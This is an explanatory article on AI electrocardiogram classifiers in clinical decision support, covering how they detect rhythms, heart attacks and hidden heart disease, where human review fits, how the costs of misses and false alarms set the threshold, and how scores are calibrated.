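# AI electrocardiogram classifiers as decision support: error costs, human review, escalation and monitoring

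## What an AI electrocardiogram classifier does and where people check it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. An AI ECG classifier is software that turns that record into a score for one or more diagnoses. Hospitals and heart-monitoring companies use these classifiers to find abnormal rhythms and heart attacks, and increasingly to identify people with heart disease that doctors can't see in the ECG. *Cardiology AI* (2026), a count from public data by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists 97 AI software products for the heart and circulation that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2006 and March 2026, of which 48 read ECGs. Apart from consumer products such as smartwatch apps, nearly all serve as decision support, meaning that a clinician makes the diagnosis and considers the software's output along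 with other information.

A person normally checks the classifier's score before it affects a patient's care. Where in the process this happens varies a good deal, depending on what the recording contains, what the software looks for and how often it is wrong.

### What an ECG records

Each normal heartbeat leaves the same sequence on the trace: a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers (which do the main pumping) activate, and a rounded T wave as the lower chambers recover. The stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave is the ST segment. Doctors make diagnoses by looking for departures from this pattern. In atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes arrive at uneven intervals. In many heart attacks, the ST segment rises.

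A lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity along one direction through the body. The standard hospital ECG records 12 leads over about ten seconds. The different views help a reader work out which part of the heart is affected, but such a short recording can easily miss a rhythm that comes and goes. If a patient has atrial fibrillation (AF) for one hour a week, a ten-second recording at a random moment has less than a 1% chance of catching it.

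Portable monitors record fewer views of the heart but can record for longer. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (Varma, Cygankiewicz and colleagues, 2021) lists handheld devices that record for between ten seconds and two minutes, and adhesive patches that record a single lead continuously for up to 14 days. Two weeks at 80 beats a minute is about 1.6 million heartbeats, far more than a doctor could read unaided.

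### From trace to flag

Older ECG programs apply rules that people wrote. The usual rule for a heart attack requires the ST segment to rise by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads, with higher cut-offs in two of the chest leads. A neural network learns its own criteria from examples. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026) describes the usual method, supervised learning. Developers collect ECGs and pair each with a confirmed diagnosis. The network produces an answer for each ECG, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error.

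The method is prone to shortcut learning. Gerlt and colleagues give the example of a training set in which many of the atrial fibrillation (AF) recordings happen to have a heart rate near 88 beats a minute. The network may learn to use that rate as a sign of AF, and then miss AF patients whose hearts beat faster or slower.

DeepRhythmAI, a working product from the company Medicalgorithmics, classifies heart rhythms in several steps. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepRhythmAI's developers pretrained the main networks on about 1.7 million five-minute strips of ECG, then fine-tuned them on about 60,000 strips of 30 seconds or less. In use, one network estimates the probability that each sample of the signal (300 per second) belongs to a QRS complex and the probability that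 the signal is readable. Six more networks then classify each heartbeat. Three analyze a long stretch of the recording and three analyze the fine shape of the wave, and the software averages their outputs into a probability for each type of beat. When the gap between beats exceeds two seconds, a separate network takes over, because a loose electrode can produce a signal much like that of a stopped heart. Finally, the software translates the sequence of beat types into a named rhythm.

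What a network can learn depends on where its labels come from. Experts assign rhythm labels by reading the same trace the network receives, so the network learns to imitate a good reader. Queen of Hearts, a heart-attack classifier from the company Powerful Medical, was trained on over 18,000 ECGs with labels from angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. A network trained this way can learn patterns that no reader would have marked, so a reader who checks the trace may be unable to tell whether the network is right.

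The output is usually a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the software counts a recording as positive. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes two thresholds that the developers of Queen of Hearts chose for one version. The main one was 0.1106, and the other, 0.5995, was chosen to match the false-alarm rate of the traditional ST-segment rule. At the lower threshold, the software caught 80.6% of blocked arteries in a test group and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the other patients. A patient who scores 0.3 would be flagged only at the lower threshold. The choice between the two depends on how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm.

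### The three main jobs

Identifying heart rhythms in long recordings is the oldest of the three jobs and has the best evidence. Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, reviewed 108 studies and found that arrhythmia detection, especially of AF, was the most mature use. The software may have to find a single 30-second episode in two weeks of signal. Johnson and colleagues set DeepRhythmAI to look for AF, long pauses, ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm from the lower chambers) and a few other conditions that a physician would want to know about.

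Detecting a blocked coronary artery is a different kind of task, because the recording lasts ten seconds and the answer is urgent. When an artery closes, the heart muscle beyond it starts to die, and doctors can often reopen the artery if they act quickly. Traditionally, they look for a STEMI, a heart attack defined by raised ST segments, but many blocked arteries do not raise the ST segment enough to meet that definition. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 25% of patients with the other, supposedly less urgent, type of heart attack had a complete blockage. Some cardiologists and emergency physicians therefore prefer the term occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), which means a heart attack from an acutely blocked artery, whether or not the ST segment is raised. Queen of Hearts looks for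 OMI. Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the FDA had authorised the product to detect heart attacks "requiring urgent cardiologist review", which implies that a specialist will be available to review the case.

The newest use of these classifiers is to flag disease that an ECG does not ordinarily reveal, such as weak pumping, thickened heart muscle or high pressure in the arteries of the lungs (pulmonary hypertension). The usual test for weak pumping or thickened muscle is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. It costs more than an ECG and fewer patients get one, so the classifier's task is to select who should. Gerlt and colleagues report that a Mayo Clinic detector of weak pumping, tested on 52,870 patients, flagged 86.3% of those with the condition and correctly gave a negative result for 85.7% of those without it. For thickened heart muscle, *Deep Learning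 Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports corresponding figures of 87% and 90%.

In June 2026 NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), a hospital system, announced FDA clearance of EchoNext, which covers several structural diseases at once. It called this the first clearance for detecting hidden heart disease from ECGs, although Innolitics lists single-disease products from 2023. The evidence for detecting hidden disease is thinner than for classifying rhythms, and performance can fall sharply outside the hospital that built the tool. The Mayo Clinic also trained a network to recognise patients with intermittent AF from an ECG taken while their rhythm was normal. Gerlt and colleagues put its AUC at 0.87 in the clinic's own test and near 0.62 in one population study. AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

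### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how a classifier errs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads one ECG from each of 10,000 patients, and the disease's prevalence among them, the share who have it, is 2%.

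| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 true positives | 980 false alarms | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 misses | 8,820 true negatives | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 180 out of 1,160, or about 15.5%, so more than five of every six flags are false. The tool is right about 90% of patients in both groups, but the healthy group is 49 times as large as the diseased group. A 10% error rate among the healthy therefore produces 980 false positives, compared with 180 true positives. The NPV is 8,820 out of 8,840, or 99.8%, but a tool that flagged nobody would score 98%.

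PPV depends on prevalence as follows:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) gives the prevalence of pulmonary hypertension as roughly 1% of the population and up to 10% of adults over 65. The same hypothetical tool, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would have a PPV of about 8% at 1% prevalence and 50% at 10%, which is one reason it matters so much which patients a tool is intended for. The product Hodson describes, Tempus ECG-PH, is for people aged 40 or older who already have symptoms such as breathlessness, and the disease should be more common in that group than in the general population.

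The gap is even wider for heart attacks. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes a US study of 1,032 patients for whom hospitals had already triggered emergency treatment. Of these patients, 58% had a STEMI. The tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of about 93% in this group.

Lindow and colleagues tested Queen of Hearts on the ECGs of 24,511 patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these patients, 1.9% had an OMI, almost the same prevalence as in the table. The software flagged 480 patients, and 243 of them had an OMI, a PPV of 51%. Its PPV was much higher than the hypothetical tool's because it wrongly flagged only about 1% of patients without an OMI, compared with 10% for the hypothetical tool. But it missed 224 of the 467 patients with an OMI, nearly half. The traditional STEMI rule did worse on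 both measures, with a sensitivity of 23% and a PPV of 17%. Ambulance crews had already sent many obvious cases straight to treatment, so the patients in this study were harder to diagnose. An employee of the software's maker co-wrote the study, but the company did not know the patients' diagnoses when it ran the software.

Error rates for long recordings depend on how errors are counted. Johnson and colleagues counted a miss only when the software overlooked every episode of a rhythm in a patient's whole recording, which averaged 14 days. That is reasonable for a doctor who needs to know whether the patient has AF, but it gives a higher sensitivity than counting each episode would. False alarms accumulate with time. DeepRhythmAI produced about 12 per 1,000 days of monitoring, or one for every six recordings. Its specificity for ventricular tachycardia of ten seconds or more was 98.2%, but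 only 27% of the patients it flagged had the condition, because fewer than one in 100 of all patients had it.

### Where a person can stand

A person can read every recording, correct the classifier's draft reading, review only the recordings it flags, audit a sample, or play no part. Real systems often combine these approaches.

The American Heart Association recommends that a physician interpret the ECG of every adult with chest pain within 10 minutes, even though the ECG machine prints its own interpretation (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023, *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage*). When a physician reads every ECG, the classifier acts as a second opinion. It can catch something the physician overlooked, but it saves no reading time.

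Computers have interpreted ECGs since 1960, and people have corrected their drafts for nearly as long. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* describes a 1976 evaluation that found the programs about 80% accurate and concluded that an experienced physician should over-read them, meaning check and correct the printed text. By 2006 computers were interpreting over 100 million ECGs a year.

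*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the automated drafts and final versions of 159,630 ECG reports from a Los Angeles hospital and found that physicians had changed 31.3% of them. Physicians deleted the phrase "anterior infarct", meaning damage to the front wall of the heart, from 44.6% of the drafts that contained it. These figures are not error rates, because any change of wording counted and an unchanged draft may still have been wrong. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, which could mean that the junior readers missed more errors.

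For long recordings, a technician whom the treating doctor never meets often corrects the draft. In the AMALFI trial of AF screening, technicians at the monitoring company iRhythm reviewed a deep-learning algorithm's findings and sent a report to the researchers in Oxford. The researchers did not do their own over-read, according to *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*.

Johnson and colleagues propose removing the technician, so that software analyses the whole recording and a physician confirms only the episodes it selects. Positive predictive value (PPV) then largely determines the physician's workload, and sensitivity determines how many patients have a diagnosis missed. For patients the classifier does not flag, this is already autonomous reporting, because no human checks their recordings.

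A cardiologist's usual reading of the ECG is a weak check on software that looks for hidden heart disease. NewYork-Presbyterian describes a comparison on 3,200 ECGs in which 13 cardiologists identified 64% of structural heart problems and EchoNext identified 77%. The echocardiogram is the real check, but the classifier prompts one only for patients it flags.

An audit can recover some of what this arrangement loses if it includes unflagged recordings. Auditing only flagged recordings gives the PPV but not the number of misses. In the 10,000-ECG example, 20 of the 8,840 unflagged recordings are misses, so an auditor would have to check about 440 of them, using a reliable test for the disease, to expect to find one. Johnson and colleagues used a less laborious method in their trial, in which panels of three experts judged strips that the software or a technician had marked. They acknowledge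 that an arrhythmia that both missed would never have reached a panel.

Consumer devices come closest to having no professional review. Innolitics notes that the patient, not a cardiologist, gets the first reading from a smartwatch ECG, on a product whose label says it does not provide a diagnosis. In the Apple Heart Study, which used a watch's optical pulse sensor rather than an ECG, 2,161 of 419,297 participants were notified of an irregular pulse. Gerlt and colleagues report that only 450 of those notified returned a usable ECG patch, and that the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation (AF) in 34% of those 450. Because AF can come and go, a patch that finds none does not prove that the notification was wrong.

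## Weighing missed diagnoses against false alarms to set the threshold

Whoever sets a classifier's threshold has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed diagnosis. That number depends on what happens to patients after each kind of error, which differs considerably between heart attacks, rhythm disorders and hidden heart disease.

### What each error leads to

When a blocked coronary artery goes unrecognised, the patient waits longer for doctors to restore blood flow (reperfusion), usually by inflating a balloon inside the artery. *The Irreversible March of Time* (Dziewierz, Zdzierak and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much this delay matters for patients with raised ST segments. After adjustment for differences between patients, 3.0% died in hospital when doctors opened the artery 30 minutes after arrival, 4.3% when it took 90 minutes and 7.0% when it took 150. If delay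 caused the whole difference, waiting 150 minutes instead of 90 would cause 27 more deaths per 1,000 patients. The true figure may be lower, because adjusted mortality barely changed when US hospitals cut their median time from 83 to 67 minutes, possibly because most of the delay happens before patients reach hospital.

The classifier can add the most for patients whose artery is blocked but whose ST segments do not meet the traditional rule, but the harm of missing these patients is less certain. *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) reports that they die at about twice the rate of other patients without ST elevation, despite being younger and having fewer other illnesses. Because this compares patients with and without a blocked artery, it does not show how many of them immediate treatment would have saved. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 review,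 describes the evidence as mainly observational, and the 2025 American guideline kept the older STEMI categories because the founding trials of emergency treatment had used them.

A missed diagnosis also tends to delay a procedure rather than prevent it. *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts* (2026) followed 665 patients after doctors cancelled their emergency alerts, and 28 of them turned out to have an acutely blocked artery. Of the 240 patients who had an angiogram, 73% had it within 24 hours of the alert.

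A false alarm can send a patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through an artery to the heart. This is invasive and expensive, and even without AI, 15–35% of emergency catheterisation activations are for conditions that only mimic a heart attack. But a patient wrongly flagged for a blocked artery may still have another serious condition. In the Swedish test of Queen of Hearts, Lindow and colleagues counted 237 false flags, and 133 of those patients were having a heart attack without a blocked artery. Doctors, who did not have the software's result, sent 349 of all 480 flagged patients for an angiogram. Acting on every flag would therefore have added at most 131 angiograms, though some of the 349 would have been done sooner, perhaps in the middle of the night.

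For atrial fibrillation (AF), a miss can leave a patient without an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents strokes by making the blood clot less readily. The protocol paper *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* puts the stroke risk of people with AF at five times that of others. Anticoagulants cut the risk by about two-thirds in patients whose AF was found in ordinary care. The harm from a miss varies by patient. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) assumes that untreated AF carries a yearly stroke risk of 2.5% for a patient who scores 2 on CHA2DS2-VASc, a checklist of age, sex and other illnesses, and 5.5% for one who scores 4. Someone with no risk factors would not normally get the drug, so missing their AF does much less harm. In *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* (Rantula, Lipponen and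 colleagues, 2026), 27 of the 116 patients scored 0 on a similar checklist.

A false diagnosis of AF can put a patient on an anticoagulant they don't need. The best-known evidence predates neural network classifiers. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reports a re-reading of 2,298 ECGs that a computer program had labelled AF. The label was wrong on 442 of them, which came from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients, the ordering doctor had not corrected the mistake. Doctors started 39 patients on inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and ordered needless tests for 90. For 43 patients, intermittent AF became the final diagnosis.

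Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, did a similar check in Swedish primary care. The program was wrong about 89 of 988 patients, and 12 of the 89 started needless anticoagulants. None of the 12 had a major bleed. The paper cites a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on these drugs. At these rates, 100 false readings would be followed by roughly half a major bleed for each year the mistakes went uncorrected, though some of those bleeds would have happened without the drug. The study's error rates come from older programs and would not apply to a current network, but a false label from any classifier can lead to a needless prescription.

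For hidden structural disease, a false alarm usually leads to an echocardiogram, which does not hurt the patient but takes up a slot that someone else could have used. Further tests may follow. Hodson notes that diagnosing pulmonary hypertension typically also requires right heart catheterisation, an invasive procedure. A miss leaves the patient where they would have been without the software, with a disease whose early symptoms are easy to attribute to something else. The harm depends on how soon those symptoms would have led a doctor to order the right test, and on how much the patient would have benefited from earlier treatment. A tool's sensitivity measures neither, so the harm from a miss is harder to estimate here than in the other two jobs.

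### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the score is a calibrated probability, so that about 30% of patients who score 0.3 have the disease. Call this probability p. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), in any unit, and suppose for now that correct results cost nothing. If the tool flags the patient, the flag is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not flag the patient, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

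(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold that minimises the expected cost is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The tool should flag a patient who scores 0.1, even though nine out of ten such patients are healthy. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a stroke or a needless scan.

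Correct results usually do cost something. A patient with a true diagnosis may need a drug for life, and the drug has side effects. With C_TP and C_TN as the costs of a true positive and a true negative, the general form is

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

C_FP − C_TN is the extra cost of flagging a healthy patient, and C_FN − C_TP is the extra cost of missing a sick one.

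Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that the costs of all four outcomes must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan gives the example of a published cost table for bank loans that assigned a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake with atrial fibrillation would be to treat the stroke that follows as a cost of a missed diagnosis and its prevention as a benefit of a correct one, which counts the same stroke twice.

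Bench's paper, which is mainly about filtering out doubtful predictions from an optical pulse sensor, applies the formula in a simple cost model. A false alarm costs about $690, for a confirmatory heart monitor and a doctor's visit. The cost of a miss is the price of treating a stroke, $44,929, multiplied by the patient's chance of having one that year. At a stroke risk of 2.5%, a miss costs $1,123 and the threshold is 0.38. The threshold falls to 0.29 at a risk of 3.7% and to 0.22 at 5.5%. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for at least two of these three groups.

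Bench sets the cost of a true positive at zero to isolate the effect of errors, but also lists first-year costs for a true positive, including the drug and the treatment of bleeds, that add up to about $4,100. That is more than the cost of a miss even in the highest-risk group ($2,471). These figures make C_FN − C_TP negative in the general formula, and Elkan shows that the cheapest policy is then to flag no one. Few patients would agree with that policy. The money spent on treating a stroke reflects only a small part of the harm to the patient, and the one-year figures leave out every later year. Bench calls the model a toy, and it is best read as a demonstration of the method.

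### The price of one more diagnosis

Counting errors can show how two settings of a tool compare, even without a calibrated score. In the earlier example of 10,000 ECGs with a prevalence of 2%, suppose that a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 90% to 97% and cuts specificity from 90% to 75%. The table also shows the same two settings in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity / specificity | Misses | False alarms |
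|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% / 90% | 20 | 980 |
| 2% | 97% / 75% | 6 | 2,450 |
| 20% | 90% / 90% | 200 | 800 |
| 20% | 97% / 75% | 60 | 2,000 |

At 2% prevalence the lower threshold avoids 14 misses and adds 1,470 false alarms, or 105 for each miss avoided. The change is worth making only if a miss is at least 105 times as bad as a false alarm. Put another way, the lower threshold flags another 1,484 patients, and fewer than 1% of them have the disease. At 20% prevalence it avoids 140 misses for 1,200 more false alarms, about 8.6 each. The software is identical in the two clinics. In general,

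false alarms per miss avoided = (fall in specificity / rise in sensitivity) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

A hospital could reasonably accept 8.6 extra echocardiograms per case and refuse 105. This is why Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue against choosing a target sensitivity in advance. The threshold needed for at least 90% sensitivity can vary widely with the prevalence and the tool's specificity. In this example, requiring 97% sensitivity would make the low-prevalence clinic perform 12 times as many extra echocardiograms for each additional diagnosis.

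Van Calster and colleagues also object to the Youden index, a common way to pick a threshold automatically. Developers choose the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Among the 10,000 patients at 2% prevalence, one point of sensitivity is 2 people and one point of specificity is 98. Choosing a threshold this way therefore counts one miss as equal to 49 false alarms, or to 4 at 20% prevalence. These ratios depend on the make-up of the test group, regardless of how bad either error is.

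### Net benefit

Medical researchers often compare tools by their net benefit, which puts both kinds of error on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the method. It starts from a threshold probability t, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. For n patients,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

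The last factor converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true positives. A doctor who acts at a 5% chance is willing to test 20 people to find one case, so 19 false alarms offset one true positive. Among 10,000 patients at 2% prevalence, the tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 180 cases and raises 980 false alarms. Its net benefit is 180 − 980/19, or about 128, equivalent to finding 128 cases with no false alarms.

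The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 patients for three doctors with different values of t, and includes ordering an echocardiogram for everyone or for no one.

| Policy | t = 0.5% | t = 5% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan if flagged, 90% / 90% | 175 | 128 | −65 |
| Scan if flagged, 97% / 75% | 182 | 65 | −419 |
| Scan everybody | 151 | −316 | −2,250 |

The more sensitive setting is best only for the doctor who would scan at a 0.5% chance of disease. The two settings have equal net benefit when t is about 0.94%, which is equivalent to the earlier 105-to-1 ratio. The doctor who wants at least a 20% chance before acting would do better to ignore the tool, because only 15.5% of the patients it flags have the disease. A decision curve plots net benefit across the plausible values of t, with one line for each policy.

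The graph is useful because people disagree about t. Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In discussions, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one at a threshold of 5%, and 1.5 at 40%. The model had a higher net benefit across that range than giving everybody or nobody advanced surgery, so the clinicians did not have to agree on a threshold before deciding that the model was useful.

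The choice between two methods sometimes does not depend on how missed diagnoses are weighed against false alarms. In the Swedish emergency departments, Queen of Hearts made fewer errors of both kinds than the traditional ST-segment rule, so it had the higher net benefit at every value of t. The comparison does not show whether the software's own threshold was the best one for those patients.

### How much a miss costs depends on the treatment

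The harm from a missed diagnosis is the benefit the patient would have gained from being diagnosed. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack in 1% of people who take it. If the drug prevents one in ten heart attacks, it is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5%. A better treatment makes a miss more harmful and lowers the threshold. If early treatment does little, a miss does little harm, even when the disease is dangerous.

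*Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation* (Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the AMALFI trial, which tested how much patients gain when screening finds AF that has caused no symptoms. The investigators randomly assigned 5,040 people in the UK, with a mean age of 78 and a moderate to high risk of stroke, to receive either a 14-day ECG patch by post or usual care. The patch found AF in 89 of the 2,126 people who wore and returned it. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the patch group and 5.4% of the usual-care group had a diagnosis of AF in their medical records. That is a difference of only 36 people, which suggests that usual care would have found many of the patch's 89 cases within that time anyway. Usual care also caught up in REHEARSE-AF, an earlier British trial. Screening with a handheld device nearly quadrupled diagnoses in the first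 year (3.8% against 1.0%), but after about four years the gap was no longer statistically significant.

People in the AMALFI patch group spent an average of 1.63 months on anticoagulants, compared with 1.14 months in the usual-care group. Strokes occurred in 69 people in the patch group and 64 in the usual-care group. The rate ratio was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.53, so the result is compatible with either a useful reduction or a harmful increase. The trial had little chance of detecting a benefit of the expected size. Half a month of extra treatment for each of 2,520 people comes to 105 patient-years. At a stroke risk of 5.5% a year, which the drugs cut by two-thirds, that would prevent about four strokes. At the bleeding rates quoted earlier, there would be three to four and a half major bleeds over the same period of treatment.

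Even four strokes may be an overestimate, because much of the AF that the patch found was brief. According to a summary by the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2025), a third of patients with AF were in it for the whole recording, and 55% were in it for less than a tenth of the time. Rohan Wijesurendra, one of the investigators, concluded that screening in this setting may have a limited impact on strokes.

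In two trials of people whose pacemakers or other implanted devices had picked up short episodes of AF, stroke risk was only about 1% a year, far below that of comparable patients with AF found in ordinary care. In NOAH-AFNET 6, the anticoagulant edoxaban doubled major bleeding and did not significantly reduce strokes. In ARTESIA, apixaban cut strokes and other clots by 37% compared with aspirin and raised major bleeding by 36%. The AMALFI protocol paper calls the net benefit of anticoagulants for such patients borderline.

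These results raise the threshold, because Bench's model counts the patient's whole risk of stroke in the cost of a miss, as if a diagnosis would have removed it. If the drug prevents two-thirds of strokes, a miss at a 2.5% yearly risk costs about $750 instead of $1,123, and the threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.48. With a 1% yearly risk and a 37% reduction in strokes, a miss costs about $170 and the threshold is about 0.8. These numbers are limited by a model that counts only money, but they suggest that one threshold for all AF is too crude. A manufacturer could require a higher score to flag a single 30-second episode than to flag AF that fills the recording.

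A missed diagnosis can still harm some patients. AMALFI enrolled people with no known AF and followed them for two and a half years, but a patient who wears a monitor because of a recent unexplained stroke has more to lose from a missed diagnosis. The investigators plan to report five-year results in 2027, which will show whether the difference in diagnoses lasts.

### Who sets the costs

The maker usually chooses the threshold first. Lindow and colleagues' Swedish test used a threshold of 0.5 on the Queen of Hearts scale, which the maker had optimised for sensitivity and specificity in people with a suspected heart attack. The software can also show the score itself, so a hospital could in principle pick a different threshold. Hodson reports that Tempus ECG-PH gives only a yes-or-no answer, which leaves the hospital with the maker's threshold. A regulator that demanded a minimum sensitivity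 would also be deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra diagnosis, probably without stating it.

Extra follow-up tests affect a hospital more directly, since it has to find the staff and scanners for them. In the 2% example, the more sensitive setting raises the number of echocardiograms from 1,160 to 2,644. An overloaded scanning department would make patients with obvious heart failure wait longer. Patients bear the consequences of both errors and may weigh them differently from the hospital. Vickers and colleagues describe one patient with school-age children who wants any cancer found early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. With AF, someone who has already had a serious bleed might reasonably want stronger evidence before starting an anticoagulant than someone whose parent died of a stroke. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that the weights can vary with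 the patient, the health system and even the clinician, and that they should be based on medical arguments.

The most natural arrangement is for makers to supply a calibrated probability, or at least the error rates at several thresholds, so that a hospital could choose a default and doctors could depart from it for a particular patient. This is more work than accepting a factory setting, and a busy emergency department may not want to adjust a threshold. But a factory setting can be wrong for a clinic unlike the one the maker had in mind, even when the software works as designed.

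Clinics also differ in what happens after a false alarm. In the Swedish primary care study, doctors accepted 36 of the 77 wrong AF readings for which their interpretation was on record. A cardiologist gave an opinion in nine cases and corrected the diagnosis in all of them. A false alarm therefore does less harm in a clinic with a specialist at hand, and that clinic can use a lower threshold.

Prevalence is another. A change in prevalence distorts the probability itself as well as the share of flags that are right, and Elkan gives the correction. It assumes that the disease looks the same on the recording in both places and that only its frequency differs. In terms of odds, meaning p / (1 − p),

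new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new clinic / odds of disease in the old one)

Suppose the maker calibrated a tool on a population where 20% of patients had the disease, and the tool gives a patient a score of 0.30. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, a patient with the same trace has about a 3.4% probability of having it. If that clinic scans everyone who scores 0.10 or higher, it will scan about 30 patients like this one to find one case, when it meant to scan no more than ten per case.

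A model can also underestimate risk. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on new patients, 23% more of them had cancer than the model had predicted. If a miss is counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% minimised the weighted total of misses and false alarms in those patients.

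## Making the confidence score match real probabilities

The threshold formula works only if a score of 0.10 means a 10% chance of disease. Neural networks rarely produce scores like that without correction. Developers have to compare the scores with patients' actual diagnoses, adjust the scores to match, and check that the adjustment still works in the hospital that will use the tool.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

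The last layer of a network computes a number, z, which can take any value. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then converts z to a number between 0 and 1, so the output always looks like a probability. It is a real probability only if z equals the log-odds of disease, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of disease.

Training only imperfectly matches the confidence score to the real probability of disease. A large network can keep reducing its training error by moving the scores of recordings it already classifies correctly closer to 0 or 1, which leaves it overconfident about new ones. A common training adjustment for rare diseases also distorts the scores. If 5% of training patients have the disease, a network can be right 95% of the time by always answering "healthy", so developers often make each diseased patient count several times. Counting each of them 19 times gives the two groups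 equal weight, but it also multiplies the odds the network learns by 19, so a patient with a true 5% chance of disease scores 0.5.

*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) applies this remedy to a network that detects weak pumping of the heart. The researchers tested the network on 4,092 patients from three clinical sites that contributed no training data. The mean score was 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. The scores were too high by about 2 on the log-odds scale, which means they overstated the odds about 7.5 times. A score of 0.45, the developers' threshold, therefore corresponded to a real chance of about 10%.

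The same network ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.88. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Conversely, a tool that gives every patient a score of 0.02 in a clinic where 2% have the disease is calibrated, but it can't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in EchoNext-Mini, a public research version of the NewYork-Presbyterian tool. The model gives one score for any structural heart disease and eleven for particular conditions. The study tested it on the ECGs of 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital, all of whom later had an echocardiogram. The average score for each of the eleven conditions was between 0.28 and 0.42, but the conditions affected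 between 0.6% and 22.4% of patients. The network's last layer adds a constant to each z, and all the constants were close to zero, which is the right value for a condition that half of patients have. The score for any structural disease was close to calibrated, averaging 0.44 against a prevalence of 47.2%, probably because that prevalence is close to half.

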